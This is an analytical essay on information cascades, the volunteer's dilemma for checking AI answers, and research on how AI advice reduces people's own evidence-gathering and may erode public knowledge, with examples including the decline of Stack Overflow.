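If each person's evidence is right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), a cascade settles on the wrong choice 25% of the time. A person who used only their own evidence would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching others helps a little. But if 11 people pooled their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong only 8% of the time, and 101 people would be wrong less than once in 10,000. Cascades lose nearly all of this extra accuracy because they start so early. Even if the evidence is very weak, the chance that no cascade has started after ten people is below 0.1%.

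Cascades are also fragile. The thousandth person to reject a good product adds nothing to the evidence behind the first two rejections. If someone then publishes one new piece of evidence in the product's favor, no stronger than what each person already has, anyone whose private evidence is also favorable will adopt the product, which breaks the cascade. A published check can therefore have a large effect even when it contradicts a large crowd.

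Users of AI advice rarely watch each other decide. But a model trained on what people write and do learns partly from their choices, and it may not be able to distinguish the choices that rest on independent evidence from those that don't. If many people deferred to an earlier model, their agreement adds no more evidence than the later diners' choices did.

Vives argues that wrong cascades depend on the special assumptions that people have few options and evidence of limited strength. If people choose from a continuous range, such as a dose or a price, and are rewarded more the closer they get to the truth, their choices fully reveal their evidence and the group eventually finds the answer. The group also finds it if someone occasionally receives evidence strong enough to outweigh any crowd. But this correction is slow, because the more people agree on the right answer, the less each further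 choice reveals. Vives considers slow learning a more robust result than wrong cascades.

### When private evidence has a price

The people in these examples get their evidence for free and then ignore it. If they had to buy it, most of them wouldn't. Consider the second person in the adoption example, who has seen the first reject the product. Favorable evidence would only make the two options equally good, and unfavorable evidence would confirm the rejection. Since the evidence can't improve the decision, it isn't worth buying. The same is true for everyone further back. Only the first person investigates, provided the evidence is worth its price to them, and everyone else copies. The whole line is then wrong 30% of the time instead of 25%.

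Ali (2018), in *Herding with costly information*, generalizes this to the principle that people seek information only if it might change what they do. Even perfect evidence is worth at most the probability that the consensus is wrong times the loss from following a wrong consensus. If an error costs $1,000 and a check costs $50, nobody who is more than 95% sure of the consensus will check. If all evidence costs at least some fixed minimum, people always stop learning before they are certain, and they may settle on the wrong answer.

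Ali shows that the conditions for avoiding this depend on the kind of decision. When people make a yes-or-no choice, some of them must be able to get evidence strong enough to overturn any consensus, with almost no effort or expense. When every change in belief leads to a slightly different action, even weak evidence is enough, as long as some people can get it just as easily. Trading belongs to the second group in Ali's model, even though traders can only buy, sell or do nothing, because the price adjusts to what people already believe.

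In Burguet and Vives's model, too, learning continues without limit only if the first bit of evidence costs almost nothing. That learning is still slower than it would be if people received the evidence without having to gather it. More public information can even make people worse off, presumably because they then gather less of their own.

In Ali's model, some people can gather information more easily than others, and those who can gather it most easily keep the group learning. With AI advice, these may be people who come across the evidence while doing something else. A nurse who is already examining the patient can notice with little extra effort that a recommended dose is causing side effects. A laboratory that measures a compound for its own project can see that an AI model's figure for it is wrong. If AI takes over some of this work, the easiest source of contrary evidence may disappear.

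Evidence that is easy to get may still be too weak to change anyone's decision. Ali compares individuals who decide one after another with a planner who makes all the decisions in turn and cares about the later ones. If weak evidence is free but strong evidence is not, the planner will learn the truth where the individuals might not, because the planner can add up many small clues that would not have changed any one decision. Ali also cites Smith and colleagues (2017), who show that when group members cannot see each other's evidence, the best rule rewards contrarians, at least if evidence is free.

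### Waiting for a volunteer

In the cases so far, people have passed on their choices but not their reasons. Someone who publishes a correction passes on the evidence itself, and one correction may be enough for everybody. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analyzed this kind of situation in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. In a power cut, for example, one call to the electricity company would help the whole neighborhood, but everyone hopes someone else will make it.

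Suppose n people would each gain b if at least one of them checked and published the result, and that checking costs the person who does it c, which is less than b. (These are new quantities, unrelated to Rogers's b and c.) Everybody decides at the same time without knowing what the others will do. If they all behave alike, each will check with some probability between 0 and 1. For this to be stable, checking and not checking must be equally attractive. Let q be the probability that a given person does not check. A person who checks gets b − c for certain. A person who doesn't gets b unless all n − 1 others also fail to check, which is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. Setting the two equal gives

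q^(n−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

Nobody checks if all n people fail to, which has probability

q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

The table shows the result when a check costs a tenth of what it is worth to each person (c/b = 0.1).

| Number of people | Probability that a given person checks | Expected number of checkers | Probability that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 23% | 2.26 | 7.7% |
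| 100 | 2.3% | 2.30 | 9.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.023% | 2.30 | 10.0% |

As the group grows, the expected number of checkers approaches ln(b/c), here about 2.3. The chance that nobody checks rises towards c/b, here 10%, even though the total benefit of a check keeps growing. When more than one person checks, the extra effort is wasted, because one check is enough. Each person's expected payoff is b − c whatever the group's size, the same as if they checked alone. The chance to free-ride therefore brings no average gain, just as copying brings none in Rogers' paradox.

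The ratio of cost to benefit (c/b) matters more than the size of the group. If each of 10,000 users could pay $50 for a check worth $100 to them, c/b would be 0.5. Half the time, nobody would check, and the expected number of checkers would be about 0.7.

A simple agreement can remove the problem. If everyone knows that one particular person will check, that person has a reason to do it and the others have none. Having people decide in a known order would also work, as long as they could see that nobody had checked yet, because the last person would then have to check. But chatbot users are mostly strangers, and none of them knows that they are last.

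### When some people have more at stake

The formula assumes that everybody has the same costs and benefits, but some institutions make the same decision many times. Suppose a check costs $50 and is worth $10 per decision, so that it becomes worthwhile at six decisions. A doctor who faces the question once won't pay for it. A hospital chain that faces it 500 times a year would gain $5,000 in a single year, so it would check even if nobody else did. It can't rely on a doctor to check instead, because no doctor would gain enough. One such chain therefore reduces the probability that nobody checks to zero.

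Several large institutions would face the dilemma again, but in a milder form. If each has c/b = 0.01, the probability that none of them checks is 0.01% for two institutions and 0.6% for ten, and it never exceeds 1% however many there are.

The formula becomes less believable when people have different stakes but each would still gain from checking if no one else did. Suppose a check costs $50 and is worth $5,000 to a hospital chain and $100 to one doctor. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each must check just often enough to leave the other indifferent between checking and waiting, so the doctor checks with probability 99% and the chain with probability only 50%. It seems far more likely that the chain would check and the doctor would wait, which is also an equilibrium.

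Large users may therefore solve much of the problem for questions they ask often. They have less reason to check advice on rare diseases. An insurer may investigate advice that leads to unnecessary treatment more eagerly than advice that leads to too little treatment, because it pays for unnecessary treatment straight away. Large users also may not publish what they find. The chain gets its $5,000 by correcting its own decisions, and telling others takes extra effort.

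### People check more than the models predict

Laboratory experiments suggest that people rely on others less readily than these models assume. In Kübler and Weizsäcker's (2004) *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory*, participants decided one after another and could each buy a private signal for a small fee. In equilibrium, only the first participant should buy a signal and the rest should copy, but participants bought more signals than that. Kübler and Weizsäcker attribute this to limited reasoning, arguing that participants followed only short chains of inference about what earlier participants knew, and that these inferences became less reliable with each step.

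Most cascade experiments give participants their signals for free and measure how they use them. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 experiments. When participants would have earned more by following others against their own signal, most did not. On average, they abandoned their signal only if the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds should have been enough.

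In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on that paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) found a smaller bias. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had set it and told participants what it was. Using the true values, and a collection of 30,683 decisions that largely overlapped with Weizsäcker's, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found that participants went against their own signal once it was 61% likely to be wrong, compared with 68% in the earlier analysis. Participants followed others in 60% of the cases where they should have, compared with 44%. They still put too much weight on their own evidence, but this cost them fairly little, as they earned 87% of what the best choice would have paid.

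Independent judgment can benefit the group even when it leaves the individual slightly worse off. In the snerdwump example, if 20% learned individually instead of the equilibrium 11%, the average gain would rise from 0.5b to 0.61b, although the learners would still get only 0.5b. In a cascade, each person who follows their own evidence despite earlier choices reveals that evidence to everyone who chooses later. The effect on the volunteer's dilemma is even larger. If each of 10,000 users had a 0.1% chance of checking regardless of incentives, ten would check on average, and the probability that nobody did would be about 1 in 20,000.

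This weakens the prediction that almost nobody will check, but it is unclear how far it applies to AI advice. Only the experiment with a fee tested whether people will pay to get a signal, rather than whether they overvalue one they already have. Its fee was small, so it doesn't show that people would pay $50 for a check worth $10. Participants were also following people much like themselves, whose mistakes they could easily imagine, and users may trust an AI more. Finally, the next person in line could see each decision in these experiments, but a user who quietly overrides an AI's answer doesn't correct anyone else's mistake.

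## Does AI advice make individuals gather less evidence, and do they decide worse?

People who get AI advice usually gather somewhat less evidence of their own. Their decisions tend to improve when the advice is better than their own judgment and to get worse when it is wrong. Worse decisions don't necessarily leave them worse off, because the effort they save also has value.

Suppose a user must choose between two options that seem equally likely to be right, and will lose $1,000 by choosing wrongly. A $50 test would show which is right. Without AI advice, the test saves an expected $500, so the user buys it and always chooses correctly. With AI advice that is right 98% of the time, the test saves only $20, so the user skips it and follows the advice. The user now gathers less evidence and chooses wrongly 2% of the time instead of never, but is better off because the errors cost $20 on average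 and the test costs $50. However, the loss may fall on someone else, such as a patient or a client. Skipping the test also removes a chance to catch an error that other users share.

### When advice ends a search worth making

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, analyze a rational person who receives AI advice and then chooses how much more evidence to gather before acting. They measure decision quality by the expected payoff before subtracting the cost of the evidence. That cost depends on how much uncertainty the evidence removes, so someone who is already almost sure can remove the remaining doubt at little cost.

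Chen and colleagues prove that AI advice never lowers the average quality of decisions when the world can be in only two states. Suppose a person without advice would search until they were 90% sure which state is true. If the advice leaves them 70% sure, they keep searching until they reach the same 90%. If it leaves them 95% sure, they stop searching, but they are already surer than they would have been without advice.

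This result does not cover the $50 test, because the test costs the same however little doubt remains. If its price were instead proportional to entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty that is zero when a person is certain, it would cost about $7 after the 98% advice. The user would still buy it at that price, and the advice would do no harm.

With three states, advice can make decisions worse even under these favorable assumptions. In Chen and colleagues' example, a doctor must decide whom to treat. The AI identifies patients with a severe condition without error but cannot tell the other two groups apart. The table applies the example's probabilities to 1,000 patients.

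| Effect of treatment | Patients | Payoff per treated patient | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a little (mild condition) | 300 | +1 | 133 | 0 |
| Does harm | 600 | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| Helps a lot (severe condition) | 100 | +3 | 86 | 100 |

Without the AI, the doctor investigates before deciding, and the treatments are worth 364 in total. With the AI, the doctor treats the 100 severe patients and investigates nobody else, and the treatments are worth 300. Although the AI's advice was correct every time, decision quality falls by 17.6%.

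Before the AI advice, an investigation could find both severe and mild cases. Afterwards, the AI catches every severe case, so an investigation can find only mild ones, and those alone don't justify investigating. Catching the severe cases adds 43 and preventing harmful treatments adds 26, but patients with mild cases lose 133.

The investigation cost 244, however, so the total after costs rises from 120 to 300. If the doctor bears that cost, the doctor gains and the patients as a group lose. Chen and colleagues prove that the total after costs never falls when entropy determines the cost of evidence, as it does here. With another cost formula and different probabilities, they find a case where it falls by 21%. That can happen only if the same investigation costs more, on average, after the advice than before, since otherwise the doctor could ignore the advice and be no worse off. A blood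 test costs the same with or without advice, so worse decisions seem a more realistic concern than a lower total.

The paper does not estimate how often real decisions meet the conditions for harm, but some common ones do not. Under entropy costs, advice never lowers decision quality when the task is to pick the right category and every correct answer is worth the same. When there are four categories of unequal value, advice can lower decision quality because it may draw attention towards a routine category and away from important ones, but the loss in the paper's example is only 0.6%.

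### Why more informative advice can hurt before it helps

If the AI diagnosed all 1,000 patients correctly, the doctor could treat every mild and severe case and nobody else, and the treatments would be worth 600. The value is therefore 364 when the AI gives no information, 300 when it identifies only the severe cases, and 600 when it diagnoses everyone. It drops at first because the partial advice leads the doctor to stop searching but doesn't make up for the lost search.

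If the AI gives a full diagnosis for some patients and reports only whether the condition is severe for the rest, it would have to fully diagnose about 21% of patients before decisions were as good as they were without any AI. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever some piece of advice does harm, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that, as in this example, first worsens decisions and then improves them. They also show that making advice easier to interpret can make decisions worse, again because people then search less.

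### Keeping people at work

An employer may care more about the quality of a decision than the effort it takes, because the worker makes that effort. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, show that such an employer may prefer a less accurate AI.

In their model, the AI finds the employer's best option with probability E. If it fails, the worker finds an option with probability e, which depends on effort. The worker's favorite option is worth only a fraction α of the best one to the employer. When the AI has the final say, the employer expects this fraction of the best possible payoff:

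E + (1 − E)eα.

The worker's effort matters only when the AI fails, so a better AI gives the worker less reason to try. If the AI succeeds with probability E, then with a simple cost of effort the worker chooses effort e = 1 − E, and the employer gets E + α(1 − E)². If α = 0.9, then without any AI the employer gets 90% of the best possible payoff. An AI that succeeds 44% of the time reduces this to 72%, and the AI has to succeed 89% of the time to bring it back to 90%.

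An employer with a mediocre AI might therefore do without it or make it less reliable. Giving the worker the final say also encourages effort, because workers can then act on what they find. Athey and colleagues describe an "antagonistic" AI, biased towards options the worker dislikes, so that the worker tries harder to find an alternative. All this depends on effort responding strongly to the quality of the AI. If effort responds weakly, or if the worker and the employer want sufficiently different things, the employer always prefers a more accurate AI.

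In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested a similar prediction on 181 professional recruiters, before chatbots were widely used. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications and judged the applicants' mathematical ability, for which Dell'Acqua had test scores. Some worked without AI. Others got recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and they knew how accurate their AI was. Recruiters could earn up to $20 for accuracy on top of their usual hourly rate. Those with the 85% AI spent less time on the applications and judged them less accurately than those with the 75% AI.

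This result came mainly from more experienced recruiters. Their independent judgment helped them improve on the weaker AI's recommendations but hurt them when the AI was perfect. Each group had only about 45 recruiters. The main comparison is between two AIs, so it does not show that advice is worse than no advice.

### Showing advice or withholding it

An organization can also choose case by case whether to show people the advice. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) work out how to do this by measuring only how often people decide correctly at each level of AI confidence. The organization should let the AI decide the cases where people do worse than the AI alone even when they see its advice. In the other cases, it should show the advice unless people's loss of effort outweighs the benefit of the information.

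In the first stage of a fact-checking experiment, 1,501 online participants each judged whether 30 statements were true, after seeing GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true. Participants could look things up, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of winning $20. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate was 0% or 100% than when it was 50%.

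In the second stage, 2,000 people judged statements both with and without advice. With advice, they consulted outside sources for 63% of statements, down from 69%, and their average time fell from 48 to 45 seconds. Their accuracy still rose. Agarwal and colleagues note that Dell'Acqua found a much larger drop in effort, nearly 40%, with a more precise AI.

| Who decides | Share of statements judged correctly |
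|---|---|
| People without advice | 68.9% |
| People with advice | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without advice | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with advice | 74.9% |

Overall, seeing the AI's advice hardly worsened the evidence that participants gathered themselves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if participants had relied only on that evidence, seeing the advice would have lowered their accuracy by 0.1 percentage points across all statements and by 2.7 points on those the AI rated very likely to be false.

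Ignoring good advice did more damage. When the AI was confident, participants would have been right more often if they had simply followed it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to participants' overconfidence in their own findings, not to distrust of the AI. Radiologists in an earlier study, reported in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), instead gave the AI's predictions too little weight and overlooked how much those predictions overlapped with what they already knew. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may judge their own abilities well but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the reverse.

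This kind of mistake does more harm when the AI is better. GPT-5.6 Sol with web access classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly. Agarwal and colleagues project that accuracy would fall to 83.0% if people saw its estimates and made every decision themselves. With the best division of labor, people would decide 14% of the statements and accuracy would reach 86.7%, barely better than the AI alone. These projections assume that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. The true gap between the AI alone and people using its estimates may be wider, because the researchers examined 20 apparent mistakes by the newer model and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous answer keys.

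### When the advice is wrong

People often fail to resist bad advice, even if they underuse good advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

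In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult it. The fourth experiment, with 843 participants, also tested the effect of money. Some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. They saw a reminder of these terms with every question.

| Condition | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
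|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

Money made participants more careful. They consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 and got more answers right, but they still did much worse than participants without AI. At these rates, an average participant would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. Participants with AI might have saved some effort in return, but the study did not measure this.

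The advice misled participants even when they hadn't asked for it. In the last experiment it appeared automatically, and with money at stake participants declined to answer 7% of the questions, compared with 39% without AI. In the third experiment, when no money was at stake, their confidence averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. People who feel that sure will see little value to themselves in checking.

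Money led participants to decline a larger share of questions, and the increase was similar with and without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected money to matter less when AI was available. The stakes were only 10 cents, so the results don't show what people would do if a mistake cost them $1,000.

Shaw and Nave, who call uncritical acceptance of AI answers "cognitive surrender", secretly varied whether the AI was right. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in one experiment with 359 participants, people followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated the pattern.

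### Who checks, and when

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports a survey in which 38% of respondents said they always verify what a language model tells them, 51% said they do so selectively, and 11% said they never do. People may overstate how often they check. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% said that high stakes prompt them to double-check, but respondents did not verify answers consistently. One respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) complained that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI." Others wanted to know how often AI is wrong, which they would need to know to decide whether checking was worthwhile.

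In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tracked whether people checked a chatbot's answers. Each of the 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that gave three correct and three incorrect answers. They could consult other sources, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some always checked and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as trust in chatbots, and not on the particular answer. Participants who used a chatbot with a warm conversational style agreed with its wrong answers more often.

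The experiment paid participants £0.10 per answer, right or wrong, so they had no financial reason to check. Those who did check may be like the people in the cascade experiments who bought more evidence than their incentives justified. Such people are useful in a population, but checking out of habit does not focus effort on the answers most likely to be wrong.

Showing how uncertain the AI is can help people check more often when it is wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw an uncertainty estimate for the whole answer reported searching the internet in 51% of the cases where the AI was wrong and 40% of those where it was right. Estimates for the individual relationships stated in an answer had a similar effect on clicking links, which 20% did when the AI was wrong and 12% when it was right. With no uncertainty display, or with one for individual pieces of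 text, there was no significant difference between wrong and right answers. People in the fact-checking experiment also spent the most time on statements the AI was undecided about. But uncertainty displays don't warn users of a shared error when the AI is highly confident in it.

### Errors made on purpose

Many of these experiments made the AI wrong much more often than it normally would be. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) shows why. The researchers asked a small open model for the answers they needed, and all of them were accurate. They then had to instruct it to write plausible wrong answers, which they edited so that participants couldn't spot them by their style. Marcoccia and colleagues instead picked questions that the AI would answer incorrectly. More capable models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the same questions correctly.

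Such experiments can show how often people accept an AI's wrong answers, but not how often they encounter them in ordinary use. If an AI is wrong half the time and users accept 80% of its wrong answers, deference leads them to a wrong answer on 40% of questions. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the same acceptance rate leads them to a wrong answer on only 1.6%.

Rejecting advice more often would not necessarily help. Suppose an AI had a 2% error rate, and its users followed correct and incorrect advice as often as Shaw and Nave's participants did. Out of 10,000 answers, they would reject about 40 wrong ones and 715 correct ones. If each question had only one right answer, this would prevent at most 40 mistakes and add 715. People would probably reject advice less often if it were usually right, but the example shows why overriding AI advice on instinct is a poor substitute for an independent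 check.

Studies that let chatbots answer normally find less harm. Yazan and colleagues describe two from 2025. In Kaiser and colleagues' study, people who used ChatGPT to choose the best of several options visited fewer outside websites than people who used Google, and did no worse. In Liang and colleagues' study, people spent less effort with Bing's chatbot than with its search engine across 24 tasks and performed about equally well. All of these experiments are too short to show whether people lose skill through regular AI use, and few reproduce a workplace where colleagues can see who relies on it.

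Planted errors can also be easier to detect than errors that several models share. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants who consulted another AI tended to answer more accurately, while those who used web search did not. But the researchers had planted the wrong answers in only one chatbot, so there was little reason to expect a second AI to repeat them. When several models make the same mistake, asking another one may only make the user more confident in the wrong answer.

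## Can falling effort wear away the knowledge that advice depends on?

Falling effort can in theory wear away this knowledge, if people cut back sharply on their own investigations and AI adds little new knowledge in their place. When an AI supplies the fix for a rare bug, the engineer doesn't search for one, and so doesn't publish a write-up that would have helped strangers. Programmers now post far fewer questions in public than they did before ChatGPT. The evidence from Reddit and Wikipedia is much weaker, and nobody has shown that public knowledge as a whole has shrunk.

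### One effort, two results

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model people who must each estimate two things. One is general and the same for everyone, such as how a disease responds to treatment. The other is specific to their own case, such as a patient's condition. An estimate counts as right if it falls within 1 unit of the truth. Each person's expected utility is

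U = (1 − k)G(X) + kG(X)G(Y) − e^α/α.

X is the precision (inverse variance) of public knowledge, and Y is the precision of what the person knows about their own case. G turns a precision into the probability of being right: G(X) = 2Φ(√X) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The weight k is the part of the payoff that requires both the general estimate and the estimate of the person's own case to be right. The rest requires only the general estimate, so knowing their own case is worth nothing to the person without general knowledge. Effort is e, and α, which is greater than 1, determines how quickly the disutility of effort rises.

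Effort produces a private signal about the person's own case and a small public signal about the general question. AI supplies only the private kind, so

Y = 1/σ² + λ_I·e + τ_A,

where σ² is the initial uncertainty about the case, λ_I is how much a unit of effort reveals about it, and τ_A is the precision of the AI advice. People increase their effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains them:

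kG(X)·λ_I·g(Y) = e^(α−1).

Here g is the slope of G, which falls as precision rises. More public knowledge therefore encourages effort, because it makes knowing one's own case more useful, and better AI advice discourages it. The value of the public signal to other people appears nowhere in the condition, so everyone ignores it. Public knowledge then changes according to

X(t+1)⁻¹ = (X(t) + λ_G·E(t))⁻¹ + Σ².

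E(t) is the community's total effort in period t, and λ_G is how much each unit of effort adds to public knowledge. Σ² is the uncertainty added each period as the world changes, such as when new drugs appear or software gets new versions. If all effort stopped, the variance of public knowledge would grow by Σ² every period.

### A recovery and a collapse

Take a community of 100,000 people with α = 1.2, Σ² = 0.25, and k, σ², λ_I and λ_G all equal to 1. Each person's effort is then too small to change Y noticeably, so the total public contribution is close to

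100,000 × (G(X)·g(1 + τ_A))⁵.

Suppose X starts at 1. With AI advice of precision 0.5, people contribute 1.28 in the first period. The variance becomes 1/(1 + 1.28) + 0.25 = 0.69, so X rises to 1.45. With advice of precision 1, they contribute only 0.18, and X falls to 0.91. The more precise advice lowers the reward for effort by a third, but effort falls by 86%.

| Period | X when τ_A = 0.5 | X when τ_A = 1 |
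|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 2.61 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 2.61 | 0.18 |
| Long run | 2.61 | 0 |

The collapse is slow, and some knowledge remains even after 50 periods. A period in the model has no set length, so it could be a month or a decade.

Whether a small stock of knowledge can recover depends on α. When the stock X is near zero, keeping it constant takes effort proportional to X², while people supply effort proportional to X^(1/(2(α−1))). With α = 1.2, that is X^2.5. If the stock halves, the effort needed falls to 25% of its former level, but the effort supplied falls to 18%. Below some point, people supply too little and the stock shrinks towards zero. With α = 1.5, the effort supplied would fall only to 50%, and even a tiny stock would recover. The dividing line is α = 1.25. Below it, collapse is locally stable, meaning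 that a community with almost no knowledge stays trapped near zero.

A community below that line can still avoid collapse if it starts with enough knowledge. In the example, the tipping point is a stock of only about 0.008 when τ_A = 0.5, but it rises to 0.07 at τ_A = 0.75 and to 0.20 at τ_A = 0.85. Once τ_A exceeds about 0.88, no positive stock can sustain itself, and the community collapses whatever its starting stock.

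### Why welfare can peak at an intermediate accuracy

Better advice immediately helps people with their own cases, but it gradually reduces the general knowledge they need to use it. The table shows where the same community ends up if it starts above the tipping point. Effort lowers welfare very little at these values, so welfare is nearly equal to the share of people who get both estimates right.

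| AI precision τ_A | Long-run X | Chance that public knowledge is wrong | Both estimates right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 3.78 | 5% | 65% |
| 0.25 | 3.37 | 7% | 69% |
| 0.45 | 2.79 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 22% | 63% |
| 0.85 | 0.90 | 34% | 54% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

Everyone in the community relies on the same public knowledge, so when it is wrong, they all share the error. In this model, the AI's mistakes about different people's cases are unrelated, so they don't produce shared errors. People share an error because they have stopped gathering the evidence that would have corrected it.

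Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, given a mild condition on how much people initially know about their own cases, welfare eventually falls as advice improves even when effort is less responsive (α − 1 above 1/4). Collapse is then no longer a trap, but knowledge still declines toward zero as τ_A grows without limit. The gradual loss therefore doesn't require the very responsive effort that the abrupt tipping point does.

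### How much depends on the assumptions

An α below 1.25 means that effort changes by more than 4% for each 1% change in its reward. A 10% smaller reward would then cut effort by more than a third. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, a critique of the model, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out that Acemoglu and colleagues never measure this elasticity. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to be low among doctors, lawyers and engineers, whose licenses, reputations and legal liability keep their effort up, and possibly high where nobody monitors effort. They propose comparing how much teams publish when they receive AI assistants at different times. That would measure the short-run response, but collapse depends on the long-run one.

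In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model leaves out experienced people who pass on knowledge for reasons other than solving their own problems. A few such people would remove the trap. If they added 0.1 per period to the stock of public knowledge in the example with τ_A = 1, the stock would settle at 0.86 instead of zero, and 54% of people would get both estimates right.

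Total collapse also requires that knowledge of one's own case be worthless without general knowledge. If knowledge of one's own case had some value by itself, people would still make some effort when X was zero, and the by-product of that effort would start to rebuild the stock, though accurate advice could still keep it low.

The baseline model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi call this its most vulnerable assumption, but Acemoglu and colleagues do relax it in an extension, where AI generates "synthetic data" with precision τ_syn each period:

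X(t+1)⁻¹ = (X(t) + λ_G·E(t) + τ_syn)⁻¹ + Σ².

This is mathematically the same as Robbins's experts, so the stock never reaches zero. The size of the contribution matters a great deal. With τ_A = 1 and τ_syn = 1, the example community settles at X = 1.79, and 69% of people get both estimates right, which is more than without any AI. Yet a contribution of 1 is less than 2% of the about 64 that people supplied each period before they had AI.

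Acemoglu and colleagues still find that better advice reduces public knowledge, because they hold AI's own contribution (τ_syn) fixed while the accuracy of its advice (τ_A) rises. Kallel and El Louadi let that contribution grow with accuracy, so public knowledge can rise as advice improves. They add that AI may increase λ_G, for instance by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report. The disagreement is over whether AI's discoveries grow faster than human contributions shrink.

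In mathematics, the zero assumption is wrong. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves cite AI systems that have proved theorems and found faster ways to multiply matrices. A computer can check such results, so everyone can rely on them, and they never go out of date.

In science, Kallel and El Louadi point to AlphaFold's predicted protein structures and to weather prediction. Google DeepMind's model predicted hurricane paths up to 30% better than official five-day forecasts in the first part of the 2026 season, according to Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). But a forecast for one storm is closer to advice about a particular case, and it needs a steady supply of new measurements.

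The model fits best where knowledge keeps changing and people have to observe it because they can't deduce it, such as the side effects of a new drug or the conflicts between two software versions. An AI agent that runs the software can also observe a conflict, but this helps other people only if the finding is shared outside the private session.

Kallel and El Louadi also argue that the model can't account for new skills, such as judging AI output, because it allows only two fixed kinds of knowledge. They note that people have feared for human thought since Socrates warned that writing would weaken memory. They admit that this history proves little about a technology that replaces reasoning and not just memory.

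One of their proposed tests does not fit the original model. They expect AI advice to get worse as public knowledge declines, and they treat this as the model's most distinctive prediction. But the precision of advice, τ_A, is constant in the original equations, so the advice stays equally precise while people lose the ability to use it. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) does model advice that gets worse. In that model, people choose between working, delegating to AI and doing nothing, and AI-generated content feeds back into training. Individually rational use of AI can then leave everyone worse off.

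### What happened to Stack Overflow

The clearest decline is on Stack Overflow. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimated that activity fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's launch, relative to similar platforms where they expected ChatGPT to have less effect. According to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), the annual number of questions fell from 1,336,266 in 2022 to 108,981 in 2025. Users asked 1,442 questions in July 2026, compared with 207,204 in March 2014, the peak month.

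The site was declining before ChatGPT. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start to around 2014, and many users blamed hostile moderation. In one sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation. Between 2020 and 2022, questions fell by about 15% a year. At that rate, users would have asked about 817,000 questions in 2025, more than seven times the actual number. Moderation alone is therefore unlikely to explain the later fall, although it may have made people more willing to leave.

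The decline would matter less if the only questions programmers had stopped asking were ones the site had already answered. Some evidence supports this. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes research by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, who found that in the months after ChatGPT's launch, posts on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%.

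Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI classifier to grade 54,600 Python programming questions. Three years after the launch, basic questions had fallen from about 33% of the total to 6.7%, and advanced ones had risen from 15% to 53.8%. The fall in basic questions was concentrated in topics with many earlier posts, which probably gave AI models the most training data.

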